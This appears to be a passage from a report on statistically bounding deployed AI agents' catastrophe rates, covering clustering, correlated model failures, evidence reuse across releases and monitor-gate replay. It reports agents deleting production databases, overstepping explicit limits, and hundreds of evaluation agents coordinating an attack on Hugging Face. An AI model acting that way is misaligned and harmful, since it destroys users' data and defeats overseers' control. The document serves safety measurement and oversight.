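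To be 95% sure that the next m tasks will be clean, we need n, the number of clean tasks so far, to be 19 times m. Twenty million clean tasks therefore give 95% confidence in only about the next million. At 11 million tasks a day, agents run about 4 billion a year, so 95% confidence in a clean year would take 76 billion clean tasks, or 19 years at that pace. Running the agents faster wouldn't shorten the 19 years, because the number of tasks in the next year would also increase.

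The same record is much more reassuring for a single user. After a billion clean tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year could put the probability of a clean year at 99.999%, provided that its tasks resemble those in the record. So a record can be more than good enough for each customer even though a catastrophe for one of them remains likely.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer with a more realistic prior. The software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put this chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

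In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion by calculating test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

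Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second.

Agents are closer to the exception. A bound of one catastrophe in a billion tasks takes 3 billion clean tasks, which is nine months at Copilot's pace and one month at 100 million a day. A rate per task isn't a rate per hour, but counting tasks can now test levels of reliability that looked untestable in 1993. The remaining difficulty, which Butler and Finelli mention in passing, is that testers must also decide whether each output was correct. This often takes longer than producing the output, and for agents it is the problem of the unknown s.

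Developers could avoid such long tests by multiplying the failure rates of an agent and a separate safeguard, but only if the two fail independently. In that case, an agent that attempts something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks and a safeguard that misses one attempt in 1,000 would together let through one catastrophic action per 100 million tasks. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption of independence in systems where several separately written programs vote. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

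A test can be too short to reveal that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level. But the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

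### Stopping when the record looks good

If a developer checks the record every day and announces a bound when the record looks good, the bound can be misleading. This isn't a problem if the record has been clean from the start, because an agent with a catastrophe rate of p₀ per task has a 5% chance of completing its first 3/p₀ tasks without a catastrophe, however often anyone checks. OpenAI's count seems to be such a record, since it runs from the start of the monitoring.

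The 95% confidence level no longer holds if the developer responds to each failure by extending the run until the agent passes. To claim a failure rate below p₀ at that level, the developer needs 3/p₀ tasks with no failures, 4.7/p₀ with one, 6.3/p₀ with two, or 7.8/p₀ with three. An agent with a rate of exactly p₀ has a 5% chance of passing at each of these points taken alone, but about an 11% chance of passing at one or more of the four. If the developer never stops extending the run, the agent will eventually pass.

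Restarting the count after every failure is worse. An agent that runs 100 million tasks a day and causes one catastrophe per 100 million tasks averages one catastrophe a day. Three days without a catastrophe, or 300 million tasks, are enough for a bound of one in 100 million. On average, the agent will complete its first such streak after 19 days, having caused about 19 catastrophes. A car fleet would take decades to have a lucky streak of that length, but agents work fast enough to have one within weeks.

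A sequential correction keeps the total chance of a false claim within 5% by dividing that 5% among all the occasions on which the developer might claim success. One simple scheme assigns 2.5% to a claim with no failures, 1.25% to a claim with one, and half the previous share for each further failure. The zero-event bound then rises from 3/n to 3.7/n. This is a small increase, but the developer has to commit to the scheme and the date on which counting starts before seeing the results.

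### What the proof costs

Showing that an agent's catastrophe rate is below p₀ takes 3/p₀ tasks without a catastrophe. Over that many tasks, an agent with a rate of exactly p₀ would cause three catastrophes on average, whether p₀ is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Testers can detect a bad agent only when it fails, so if the tasks are real, the people who rely on the agent bear the losses. Running the tasks in a sandbox avoids these losses, but then the developer must assume that the agent behaves the same way outside it.

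Good agents can fail the test too. An agent with half the permitted catastrophe rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p₀ tasks without a catastrophe, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. For a 95% chance of passing, an agent's rate has to be 58 times lower than the permitted one. A longer test that allows a few catastrophes lets more good agents pass, but a bad agent will cause more catastrophes before the test ends.

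A developer can at least limit early losses by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a scheme for automated cars in which each period of safe driving justifies a somewhat larger deployment. Under a uniform prior, a developer who required 95% confidence that each stage would pass without a catastrophe could add only one task for every 19 already completed. Going from a million clean tasks to a billion would take about 135 stages, each with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the chance of completing them all without one would be one in a thousand. The published scheme uses conservative Bayesian inference instead, so strong evidence from before deployment can justify larger steps.

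## Why tasks in the same deployment are not independent tests

The zero-event bound of 3/n treats every task as a separate test of the agent. This is valid only if the outcome of one task does not help predict the outcomes of others. This condition often fails for agents, because many of their tasks share whatever makes a catastrophe possible. At PocketOS, a file contained an access token with overly broad permissions, and any task in which an agent read that file could have ended in a deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the outdated record of the infrastructure could have misled the agent in other tasks too. A million clean tasks at companies without such a token or record would not have tested for either danger.

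A deployment is one installation of an agent, with its own model version, permissions, instructions and environment. Failures cluster when they tend to occur together in the same deployment or model version. Clustering can make a long record much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tasks would be.

### What tasks have in common

The smallest cluster is a set of repeated runs of one task, which developers use to test an agent's consistency. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variation in such results into differences between tasks and the agent's inconsistency on the same task. Extra runs average out the inconsistency, but they don't cover any new tasks.

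Tasks for one user share that person's habits, such as approving commands without reading them. All tasks in a deployment also share credentials, backups and standing instructions. If the instruction file lists the production database's address as the test database's, every task that uses a database is dangerous.

Deployments also share causes of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes several. Every agent built with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, had a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data. After an update in 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-4o began flattering users, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. A weakness in a protocol that most agents use to connect to tools could affect the customers of every provider.

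A task belongs to several of these clusters at once, because one model version runs inside many agent products and one product may offer several models. Agents can also fail together by influencing each other. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating through a shared server (Russo, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026).

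### How much a clustered record is worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how alike the outcomes within one cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

Russo illustrates this with two code repositories. One resolves three proposed changes after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Most of the variation lies between the repositories, so ρ is high. It would be lower if waits varied more within each repository, even if the difference between the repositories' typical waits stayed the same.

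For catastrophes, which either happen or don't, ρ has a more concrete meaning. Let p be the average catastrophe rate. Take a task that ended in a catastrophe, and pick another task from the same deployment at random. The chance that it ended in one too is

p + ρ(1 − p),

which is almost exactly ρ when p is tiny. A ρ of 0.01 looks small. But in a deployment with 100,000 tasks, it means that a randomly chosen catastrophe has about 1,000 others alongside it on average.

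The loss of information follows from the same number. Suppose that each of K deployments runs m tasks. Each task adds some variance, v, to the number of catastrophes in its deployment. Each task also has a covariance of ρv with each of the m − 1 others. The variance of the deployment's total is therefore

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tasks were independent, it would be just mv. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information:

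n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives an example with language models instead of tasks. Five models judged the same software packages, and their answers were so correlated (ρ ≈ 0.52) that the five were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent models.

Since n is K × m, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ as m grows, without exceeding it. With 1,000 deployments and ρ at 0.01, the limit is 100,000 independent tasks. The first 1,000 tasks in each deployment bring the effective sample size to about 91,000. Another 99,000 tasks in each deployment add only about 9,000 to that, so exceeding 100,000 requires more deployments.

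### Four bounds from one clean record

Suppose 1,000 deployments have each run 100,000 tasks, and none of these 100 million tasks ended in a catastrophe. We want an upper bound on the catastrophe rate in other deployments of the same kind.

If all tasks are independent, the bound is 3 divided by 100 million, or 3 in 100 million.

If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99,999 × 0.01, or about 1,001. The effective sample size is 99,900, and the bound rises to 3 in 100,000.

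A beta-binomial calculation uses the same ρ but models the deployments in more detail. It gives each deployment its own catastrophe rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1), so a ρ of 0.01 means that a + b is 99. The chance that a deployment completes m tasks without a catastrophe is

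(1 − a/99) × (1 − a/100) × … × (1 − a/(98 + m)).

For small a, this is close to e^(−aS), where S is the sum 1/99 + 1/100 + … + 1/(98 + m). With 100,000 tasks per deployment, S is 6.92. The chance that all 1,000 deployments have no catastrophic actions is then e^(−1,000 × 6.92 × a), which falls to 5% when a is 0.000433. Dividing by 99 gives an upper bound on the average rate of 4.4 in a million.

The last bound makes no assumption about ρ. A bad deployment might fail at every task, so we can count each deployment as only one test. This gives 1,000 tests and a bound of 3 in 1,000.

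All four calculations allow for the same share of failing deployments. If 0.3% of deployments have at least one catastrophe in their first 100,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 deployments will contain three failing ones on average and none about 5% of the time. The bounds differ because the calculations assume different numbers of catastrophes in each failing deployment.

| Assumption | Catastrophes per failing deployment | Upper bound per task |
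|---|---|---|
| All tasks are independent | 1 | 3 in 100 million |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.01 | 146 | 4.4 in a million |
| Design effect with ρ = 0.01 | 1,001 | 3 in 100,000 |
| A bad deployment fails at every task | 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

Each bound is three times the number in the middle column, divided by 100 million.

The design effect and the beta-binomial model use the same ρ, but their bounds differ by a factor of seven. If we pick a catastrophe at random, the design effect is the expected number of catastrophes in its deployment. This way of picking favors deployments with many catastrophes, so the average is 1,001. The zero-event bound depends on the plain average over deployments with at least one catastrophe, which is only 146 in the beta-binomial model. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000, that model would produce a clean record about once in a billion repetitions, instead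 of once in twenty.

The design effect describes variance, and two sets of deployments can have the same variance but very different chances of a clean record. If a few bad deployments fail on 1% of their tasks and the rest never fail, ρ is about 0.01 and the correct bound is 3 in 100,000. If instead 99% of catastrophes are isolated accidents spread evenly over all deployments, and the other 1% come from extremely rare deployments that fail at every task, ρ is again 0.01 but the correct bound is 3 in 100 million. Calculating the bound therefore requires knowing how failure rates vary across deployments, not just ρ. The bound from the design effect is still cautious, because no other mix of deployment rates with the same ρ gives a noticeably higher one.

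*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between pairs of models in a group does not determine how often all of them fail on the same question.

This penalty for clustering applies to claims about new deployments. If the same 1,000 deployments continue unchanged, the bound on their average rate is still 3 in 100 million, however unequal their individual rates are. For any given average, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal, so unequal rates only make the bound more conservative. A company that cares only about its own deployment has 100,000 clean tasks and a bound of 3 in 100,000. But adding a credential or rewriting an instruction file makes an old deployment partly a new one.

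### Why a clean record cannot reveal ρ

Estimating ρ means finding deployments with at least one catastrophe and counting how many others each had. A record without catastrophes contains no such deployments. Its variance is zero both between and within deployments, so the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero.

Observing a handful of catastrophes would not help much in estimating ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which calculates intraclass correlations for agents' benchmark scores, warns that rare but severe failures inflate the variance within clusters far more than their frequency would suggest. One or two such failures could therefore change the estimate considerably.

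Minor failures are common enough to measure, so their clustering can stand in for the clustering of catastrophic actions. Several studies group agents' work by repository. A repository roughly corresponds to a deployment, because the work in it shares code, instruction files and often a developer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories in an early release of *SWE-chat*. They found a ρ of 0.155 for how far agents departed from their stated plans and 0.082 for how much they left out of their final reports. Russo found a higher ρ of 0.39 for how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed in 392 repositories, but that time depends on a project's maintainers as well as the agent. The variance between repositories in how they handled pull requests was also 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests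 as for people's.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers another dataset, of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. It uses a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The difference, 0.18, is roughly the correlation between neighbouring sessions. Sessions further apart are probably less alike, so ρ for whole repositories is probably lower.

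All seven types of problem that Tang and colleagues identified tended to recur. Operational errors, such as malformed commands and wrong file paths, were the most persistent. Among sessions with a problem, an operational error was about four times as likely as usual if the previous session had one.

If catastrophes had a ρ of 0.155, the clean record of 1,000 deployments would give a bound of 5.5 in 100,000 with the beta-binomial model and 4.6 in 10,000 with the design effect. But a ρ estimated from common failures may not apply to rare ones. Suppose the catastrophe rate is 1 in 10 million tasks, and one catastrophe makes a catastrophe in any other task of the same deployment four times as likely, the same increase as for operational errors. Each other task then has a 4 in 10 million chance of catastrophe, so ρ is only 3 in 10 million. With 100,000 tasks per deployment, the design effect is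 1.03, and clustering hardly changes the bound. If the correlation of 0.18 applied instead, each other task would have an 18% chance of catastrophe.

How strongly catastrophes cluster within deployments depends on what causes them. If agents are more careless in messy projects, those deployments might have several times the average rate, and the bound of 3 in 100 million would be nearly right. But if an instruction file contains the wrong database address, the agent could make the same mistake whenever it needs that database. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club look more like this second case, so assuming weak clustering would be risky, although three well-known incidents can't establish how strong the clustering usually is.

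Some evidence also suggests that severe failures differ in kind from minor ones. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, the agent had overstepped explicit limits, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the 1,361 episodes whose damage was easy to reverse. If agents often write faulty code in a repository, that does not necessarily mean they will destroy things there.

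Irreversible commands would probably be a better stand-in for catastrophic actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 of them among 355,942 tool calls, including recursive deletions and commands that overwrite a project's history. Most irreversible commands do what the user wants, but an agent has to issue one before it can delete anything permanently. If the same few repositories account for most of them, the opportunities for catastrophe are clustered too. A developer could also record commands that a permission system blocked, to see where an agent would have done damage without it.

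Uneven deployment sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The current release of *SWE-chat* has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, but about 16% of them come from a single repository. If all the repositories were the same size and ρ were 0.1, the sessions would be worth about 5,200 independent ones. When clusters differ in size, m in the design effect is the average, over all sessions, of the size of the cluster each session belongs to. The large repository raises this average to at least 480, which reduces the effective sample size to below 400. A company whose agents do most of their work for a few large customers would have the same problem.

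Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared how soon developers change code written by agents and by people. For the agent Devin, the number of analyses in which developers changed its code sooner than human code fell from 15 to 3 with a different method of estimating the variance.

### Whether different models fail separately

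So far, the example has treated the 1,000 deployments as independent. If they all use one model version, a defect in that model affects all of them. Spreading the deployments over several models would help only to the extent that the models fail on different tasks.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more.

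In a group of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and an only slightly lower 0.46 between models of different families. Under the design-effect formula, 15 models with a correlation of 0.46 provide about as much information as two independent models.

Even that may be optimistic for failures that affect every model. When Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The factor is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but its 90% interval is 1.7 to 3.4.

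Programs written by coding agents often fail on the same inputs, like the human-written programs that Knight and Leveson tested. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that agents had written separately for the same job, in Pascal, Python and Rust. Among pairs of programs by the same agent for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs by different agents, 87 of 158 did. In another 50 of those 158 pairs, the failures were not positively correlated, so a second agent sometimes provides a real check.

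A provider's name is a poor guide to which models fail separately. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families. When groups of five models voted, the groups chosen for their differences gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, which is a useful reduction but far from independence.

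These studies tested answers and programs, not destructive actions. Models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. Agents could likewise make the same mistake as each other because something in their environment is misleading, such as an outdated infrastructure record.

### Fixing a shared defect once

Clustering also has an advantage, because one fix to a shared defect can prevent many catastrophes. For example, revoking a token with overly broad permissions protects every later task in that deployment, and correcting the model protects all its users.

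Stopping an agent quickly can undo the effect of clustering on the bound. The bound of 3 in 1,000 tasks assumes that a failing deployment could cause 100,000 catastrophes, but its owner would probably switch the agent off after the first deleted database. If every owner did this, each failing deployment would cause only one catastrophe. The record is consistent with up to about three failing deployments in 1,000, so the bound would return to 3 catastrophes per 100 million tasks. This lower bound holds only if owners notice the damage at once. A deleted database usually stops a service, but an agent that slowly corrupts records could go unnoticed for months.

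Trout and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to catch shared defects early. Security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale, and developers patched them quickly. Providers offer several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready.

A second provider helps most when the main one has an outage, because the software can detect that the model has stopped responding. An agent that deletes the wrong database still responds normally, so nothing triggers a switch to the second provider.

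Fixing a defect in a model also takes longer than switching off one agent. The first victim can stop its own agent, but everyone else's agents keep running until somebody traces the failure to the model. Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures for the figure that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. At least one of them must therefore serve more than a quarter of all deployments.

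Suppose that this provider also handles a quarter of the tasks, and that all agents together run 100 million tasks a day. A defect that causes a catastrophe in one of every 100,000 tasks would then cause 250 a day. If the provider took a week to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, there would be 1,750 catastrophes. Users could easily notice GPT-4o's flattery, but a defect that appears once in 100,000 tasks, at companies that don't share reports of failures, could take much longer to trace. If the trigger reached all deployments at the same time, as a faulty update to a popular tool might, most of the damage could happen before anyone could respond.

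Trout and colleagues report that insurers handle shared failures by excluding some of them, such as large outages at model providers, and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Insurers don't yet rely on quick fixes for these failures.

There are also too few providers for a clean record to be very informative about defects at that level. If we count each of the three as one independent test and none has had a serious defect, the upper bound on the share of providers with such a defect is 63%.

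## Whether past tasks say anything about the next model

A clean record describes the system and the use that produced it, and both keep changing. The evaluation organisation METR added four successive OpenAI models to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* between November 2025 and April 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A company that builds up a long record with one model may be using another by the time it calculates the bound.

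The software around the model changes too, including the rules for which commands need approval. A customer may give the agent new credentials. Users hand over longer tasks, new users bring different habits, and supervision loosens as users switch on automatic approval. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue that a model's risk can change with the data, the hardware and the conditions of use. The same behaviour can do more harm to some users than to others.

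Applying an old bound to a new setting requires a transport assumption, that a rate measured in one setting also holds in another. A safety claim needs only the weaker assumption that the new rate is no higher than the old one. The old record can't confirm even this, since it contains no tasks done by the new model.

### Restarting the count or discounting it

On the strict view, tasks completed by earlier models don't count as evidence about a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) comes close to this view for machine-learning software, arguing that data from earlier versions probably can't be used to support a reliability claim because nobody can explain the models well enough. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and show that the code that deletes files hasn't changed. Retraining can change a whole model at once, and comparing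 the versions this way doesn't show what the change does.

The strict view is safe, but if applied consistently, it would restart the count even after a new credential or an edited instruction file, so hardly any record could grow long. It also discards evidence about the parts that stayed the same. If an agent's record is clean because its permissions keep it away from production data, that record should count as evidence about a new model with the same permissions.

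*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises current practice as "all-or-nothing" because assessors either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. Regulators in several industries accept that a changed system may enter service if it is no worse than the existing one. US medical device rules, for example, require "substantial equivalence". But these rules don't specify how much the old evidence should count.

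The lenient view is that old evidence counts at a discount. A simple way to choose the discount is to ask how much worse the release could have made the agent. Suppose it multiplied the catastrophe rate by at most k. If the new version's rate is p, the old version's rate was at least p/k, and the chance that both records are clean is at most

e^(−(n_new + n_old/k) × p).

Setting this to 5% gives

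p ≤ 3 / (n_new + n_old/k).

If a release made the agent at most k times as dangerous, each old task counts as 1/k of a new one. Counting it as a tenth, for example, assumes that the agent became at most ten times as dangerous. Full pooling, as in Waymo's mileage total, assumes that no release increased the risk. The strict view sets no limit on k, so old tasks count for nothing.

### A release every 60 days

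Suppose an agent runs a million tasks a day for 60 days without a catastrophe. The upper bound on its catastrophe rate is 3 in a million tasks after the first day and 5 in 100 million after the last. The provider then replaces the model. If the new model also causes no catastrophes, its bound depends on how much weight the 60 million old tasks are given.

| Weight of an old task | Bound per 100 million tasks, 1 day after the release | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
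|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict view) | 300 | 43 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 188 | 39 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 23 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 (full pooling) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The choice of weight changes the bound by a factor of 60 on the first day, but only by a factor of two by day 60. The transport assumption therefore matters most just after a release, when there is the least new evidence to check it against. With a weight of 0.5, the first-day bound of 9.7 is based on 31 million effective tasks, of which the new version ran only one million.

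Under the strict view, the first-day bound still allows three catastrophes a day. Before the first task there is no bound, yet the provider may already have moved every user to the new version. A version that causes one catastrophe per 100,000 tasks would cause ten on its first day. If it received only 1% of the tasks at first, it would cause about one every ten days, which would give people time to react.

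With a release every 60 days, the discounts also compound. At a weight of 0.5, a task from two versions ago counts for a quarter, and all earlier versions together never count for more than 60 million tasks. At a weight of 0.1, they never count for more than 6.7 million, so the bound on the first day of any release stays above 39 per 100 million, even after decades without a catastrophe. An agent with more traffic can reach a lower bound. At the Copilot sample's 11 million tasks a day, 60 clean days would bring the strict bound down to 4.5 in a billion, but only if one model version ran all of those tasks.

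All of this requires records that show which version ran each task. Salako and Muhammad describe logs for automated cars that tag each decision with the software version and driving conditions, so an assessor can pick out the matching records. Even with such tags, an agent's log may not show when the provider changes a model but keeps its name.

### When the release might have made things worse

Any particular limit on k is hard to defend, because a release could break something badly. An assessor might prefer to state their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out what that confidence implies for cars.

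In its example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. That is just enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that it met its engineering goal to accept that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than version A, version B needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as version A.

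The result is surprising, since the assessor has more evidence than at the start and thinks the update is probably fine. There is a 10% chance that version A missed its goal and a 20% chance that version B is worse than A. In the worst case, the two never occur together, so the chances add up to 30%, leaving only 70% confidence that version B meets the goal. An assessor who has independent grounds for 90% confidence in version B would do better to ignore version A's miles.

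Suppose an assessor wants to show that a new version of an agent causes fewer than one catastrophe in 100 million tasks. The old version has run 60 million tasks without a catastrophe, and the assessor was 90% confident that it met a goal a hundred times stricter. By the same formula, the new version needs about 15 million clean tasks if the assessor is certain it is no worse than the old one, 34 million if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and 132 million if 90% confident. At a million tasks a day, 132 million would take more than four months, and the provider would have replaced the model twice by then.

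A longer old record reduces the number of new tasks required only up to a point. At 90% confidence, the requirement reaches its minimum of about 93 million new tasks when the old record has about 450 million clean tasks. Beyond that it rises again, an effect the study calls "too good to be true". A clean record that long suggests that the old version hardly ever fails, but the worst prior pairs an almost perfect old version with a worse new one. Under that prior, an excellent old record is evidence that the update made the model worse.

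It would be hard to justify from experience 99% confidence that a new release won't raise the catastrophe rate. By the rule of three, showing that at most 1% of releases raise the rate would take about 300 releases that didn't. Catastrophes are also so rare that it would be hard to tell whether any one release had raised the rate.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, so each counted for about 0.12 of a summer scenario on average, and further winter scenarios added less and less. The car's software stayed the same, which makes this an easier case than moving to a new AI model.

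### What old logs can show about a changed agent

Logs record more than the number of failures, so a company may be able to use them to tell what a change would have done. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out when a company can use its logs to approve a change before making it. In their setup, a second model, called a monitor, scores the risk of each tool call. A gate then uses the score to decide whether to run the call, end the episode (one recorded run of the agent), or refuse the call and let the agent try something else.

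The method replays each logged episode under the new rule until the rule would have led to a different action. If that never happens, the logged outcome stands. If the new rule would have ended the episode, the log shows everything up to that point, and the company declares how to value the stop, for example as a failed task with no further harm. If the agent would have continued differently, the log can't show what it would have done. The company then needs similar logged cases or a rerun from a saved copy of the agent's environment. Without either, it can only assume the best and worst outcomes.

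Suppose an agent made four calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a proposed gate ends any episode with a score above 0.94. The gate would stop this episode at the third call, which would prevent harm done by the fourth call but not by the second. If the log records only that the episode was harmful, we can't tell whether the gate would have prevented the harm. In one experiment, leaving out the time of the harm raised the upper bound on the harm rate from 6.4% to 15.9%.

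The method assumes that the change doesn't affect anything else, including the tools, the users and any part of the model that isn't replaced. It also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the change before the new rule applies. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it gave up on tasks more often than the replay had predicted.

The main experiment used a log of 7,200 sandbox episodes and counted any violation of the sandbox's rules as harm. The researchers tested two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent retry. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if its harm rate was at most 25% and its success rate at least 37%, both with 95% confidence. Using the log alone, they estimated a harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second. Both ranges include 25%, so the log was not enough to decide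 whether to approve either gate.

Rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have interrupted gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, while live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. Both methods led to rejecting the first gate and approving the second. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that could support both decisions.

Given the same inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced every logged episode, but a new model reproduced none of 99. The old log therefore could not establish anything about the new model. This favours the strict view, but it doesn't show that the new model's harm rate was different, because two models can write different commands and be equally unlikely to delete a database.

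The environment can change how often an agent breaks the rules, even when the model stays the same. In another experiment, an agent broke the rules in 17.8% of episodes that started from a clean workspace, but in only 11.5% when it took over a workspace from another agent. Testing it from a saved copy of the handover gave a rate close to 11.5%.

These harm rates are thousands of times higher than the catastrophe rates that need bounding, and the method is much harder to apply to rare events. Let m be the share of episodes that need rerunning and γ the largest error in the probabilities that the reruns produce. Zhao, Xu and colleagues prove that if m × γ is at least as large as the gap between the true rate and the permitted one, no test based on reruns can reliably tell a safe change from an unsafe one. For a new model that departs from every logged episode, m is 1, so showing that its catastrophe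 rate is below one in a million would require reruns that match live use to within one in a million. In the experiments, live harm rates were between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points above the estimates. Some of that difference may be chance, but even 0.1 percentage points is a thousand times larger than one in a million.

### Whether incidents have grown more slowly than use

Evidence on how past releases changed the failure rate would help in choosing a discount. Trout and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They found that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

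Both figures are averages of several data series, each divided by its 2023 value where one exists. The incident index combines reports in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage, with lawsuits over generative AI and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. These disclosures include banned accounts, removed content and reports of child sexual exploitation. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice because the other series mainly reflect consumers.

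By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 20% of its starting value. Leaving out any one series gives a figure between 11% and 31%. When Trout and colleagues left out two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left only company disclosures in the incident index, which rose 146-fold because those disclosures contain very little data for 2023.

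These tests show that the fall doesn't depend on any one source, but they can't correct for biases that several sources share. Companies have reasons to hide failures, and journalists may lose interest in ordinary ones as AI becomes routine. Both would lower the ratio without an improvement in safety. Better detection raises it, because companies that look harder find more violations. The incident index also counts attempts that companies blocked and claims that no court has decided alongside actual harm. Trout and colleagues call it "a very noisy signal" and, because three annual figures can't establish a trend, conclude only that usage has grown substantially faster than incidents.

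The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation measures and the reports it received or made grew 5.1-fold, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the number of measures and reports per message fell by about 12%. The underlying rate of incidents may have fallen further, since better detection would raise these counts.

For a bound on catastrophic actions, the index offers limited support for the lenient view. It suggests that the average release did not make common failures more frequent, but it mostly covers chatbots, and a single bad release would hardly change it. It also gives every incident the same weight, so the rate of catastrophes could rise while the rate of incidents falls. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits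 over deaths in 2025.

### What longer tasks do to the rate

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

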